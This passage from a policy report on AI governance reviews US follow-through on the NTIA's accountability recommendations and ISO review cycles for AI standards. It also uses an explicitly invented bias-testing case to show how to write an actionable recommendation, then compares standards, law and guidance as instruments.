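| Support research on testing and evaluation | NIST's AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025 and continues to evaluate models |
| Require independent evaluation of high-risk AI where needed | Agencies must test their own high-impact AI, but no general federal law requires outside evaluation of private systems |
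| Build central capacity, for example registries of high-risk uses, incidents and audits | Agencies list many of their own uses of AI, as they did before the report; no national registry covers private ones |
| Require sound AI practices from government contractors | The White House budget office issued purchasing rules in 2024 and replaced them in 2025 |

The government has done most on research, guidance and its own purchasing, and least on anything that would bind private companies. Even where the government did what the NTIA recommended, the NTIA's report may not have been the reason. On 28 March 2024, one day after the report came out, the White House budget office told agencies to test their own riskier AI, so it must have written those rules earlier. NIST attributes its zero drafts to complaints about standard-setting and doesn't mention the NTIA.

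The way the report framed its recommendations probably didn't help. It addressed them to "federal agencies" or "the federal government", so no particular agency was responsible for any of them. Its executive summary gave no deadlines or costs and told agencies to use "existing and/or new authorities", which left open whether Congress had to act. Nobody had to report back on progress.

More precise wording might not have been enough, because a recommendation also needs people in power who want to carry it out. In January 2025 the new president revoked the executive order on which several of the recommendations relied. The report also made a specific request that Congress establish and fund the National AI Research Resource by law, but the resource remained a pilot.

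A report's recommendations are more likely to be acted on if the people who wrote them can also act on them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led a House task force on AI that published its report in December 2024. Sixteen months later they introduced a bill that combines more than 20 proposals and acts on many of the report's recommendations, according to the Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). Introducing a bill is still far from passing a law, but the NTIA had no way to do even that.

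### Periodic review of international standards

ISO reviews each of its international standards at least every five years. National standards bodies vote over about five months on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each one. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028. If a revision then took three years, as a new standard usually does, a fault found today might remain in the text until about 2032.

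A committee can correct a mistake or publish an amendment at any time, without waiting for the review, if enough national bodies agree. ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard, appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and SC 42 later began work on an amendment to cover generative AI. Anyone who finds a serious fault should therefore ask their national body to propose an early amendment, with wording ready for the committee to discuss.

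The review mainly checks whether countries have adopted the standard and whether people use it, so a popular standard that does nothing for safety could easily be confirmed. Anyone with evidence about a standard's effects has to bring it to a national body, which can be difficult for outsiders. In *Role of Standards* (2024), the NTIA calculated that buying the ISO, IEC and IEEE standards mentioned in the comments it received would cost more than $1,700. It also found that the public couldn't read the draft of ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, at that stage without joining the development process through a national body.

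### What makes a recommendation usable

Suppose the EU has published its standard on bias, and clause 7.3 requires providers to report the gap in shortlisting rates between groups but not its uncertainty. The Rotterdam company could report a gap of 1.9 percentage points for its CV-ranking tool without mentioning that the true gap might be more than 8. A researcher examines 40 randomly chosen test reports and finds that 31 give no confidence interval. She recommends that "standards bodies should strengthen the statistical requirements for bias testing".

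Few people would disagree with her recommendation, but it would not require anyone to act. A committee could claim to have followed it by adding a sentence about the importance of statistics. To make it usable, she needs to supply seven things.

| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The finding | Clause 7.3 requires the size of each gap but no confidence interval |
| The strength of the evidence | 31 of 40 randomly chosen reports gave no interval |
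| An addressee with power to act | JTC 21, the committee responsible for the standard |
| The instrument | An amendment to clause 7.3 |
| The cost | Four hours of work for each system, or about €800,000 for 2,500 systems at €80 an hour |
| A deadline | Public enquiry on the amendment by 30 June 2028 |
| A measure of success | A correct interval in at least 90 of 100 randomly chosen reports written in 2030 |

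Her recommendation might then read: "By 30 June 2028, JTC 21 should send to public enquiry an amendment to clause 7.3 requiring a 95% confidence interval for every reported gap." The committee can accept or reject the proposal, and anyone can check in July 2028 whether it has acted.

Her evidence supports this recommendation but wouldn't support a much stronger one. In her sample, 31 of 40 reports gave no interval. The true share is probably between 62% and 88%, so the omission is clearly common. But she hasn't shown that reporting intervals makes hiring fairer, so her measure of success is whether reports improve. Finding out whether discrimination fell would take an impact evaluation with a comparison group.

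What she should recommend depends partly on the work involved. She could recommend that every provider prove its gap is below three points, which would protect applicants better, but the Rotterdam company would need roughly 13,000 suitable applicants to do so, and most small firms could never find that many. Reporting an interval takes a few hours with data the company already has, and it lets an employer see that a small test proves little.

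The researcher also needs to address her recommendation to a body that controls what she wants changed. The European Ombudsman, for example, could address suggestions on openness only to the Commission, although CEN and CENELEC run the committee. If JTC 21 rejected the amendment on confidence intervals, the researcher could ask a member state to object formally. The Commission could then restrict the citation so that clause 7.3 no longer gave a presumption of conformity. Mentioning the possibility of a formal objection in the recommendation gives the committee a reason to take the amendment seriously.

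Laws can be vague in the same way. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request the standards on joint compliance "without undue delay", but set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for its guidelines on the same overlap, so only the guidelines can be shown to be late.

### Standard, law or guidance?

The instrument is often the hardest of the seven elements to choose. Amending a standard, changing the law and issuing guidance differ in speed, legitimacy and how easy the result is to revise.

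| | Speed | Legitimacy | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | About three years at ISO and IEC, and six on average in Europe | Experts reach consensus, but companies have more resources to take part | Possible at any time, but usually slow |
| Law | Over three years for the AI Act, and eight months for its 2026 amendments | Elected politicians decide in public | Needs a new political majority |
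| Guidance | Often months | Officials decide, sometimes after consultation | Easy, including for officials who want to weaken it |

It can be hard to predict how quickly laws, standards and guidance will change. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in eight months because a deadline was approaching, while the standards meant to add technical detail were more than a year late. Guidance can be slow too. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plans that providers use to monitor their systems after sale. In 2026, the European Union replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The change gives providers more freedom to suit the plan to their organisation, but the guidance may arrive only three months before many of them need it. Authorities also can't penalise a provider merely for ignoring a voluntary template.

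Legitimacy matters most when the missing rule requires a value judgement, such as how large a difference in a system's results for men and women to allow. The NTIA points out that standards without such limits stay useful as technology changes, but that separate legal rules then have to set the limits.

For the bias example, the best solution is probably to use all three. The law would specify which groups a provider must compare and who sets the maximum gap. The standard would define how to measure the gap, and guidance would give a worked example for a CV-ranking tool. If a better statistical method appeared, JTC 21 could change the standard without reopening the political argument. But a provider would have to read three documents, which might contradict each other, so somebody would need to check them together after every change.

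The Commission can also change specified parts of an EU law by itself through a delegated act, which is faster than a full amendment. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can use one to require outside assessment of hiring tools, for example. But the AI Act grants no such power over accuracy or bias thresholds, so the Commission would have to set those through a standardisation request, common specifications or a new law. It can issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 much sooner. These wouldn't bind a court, but they may be the only new advice on acceptable gaps that could reach the Rotterdam company before its obligations begin in December 2027.
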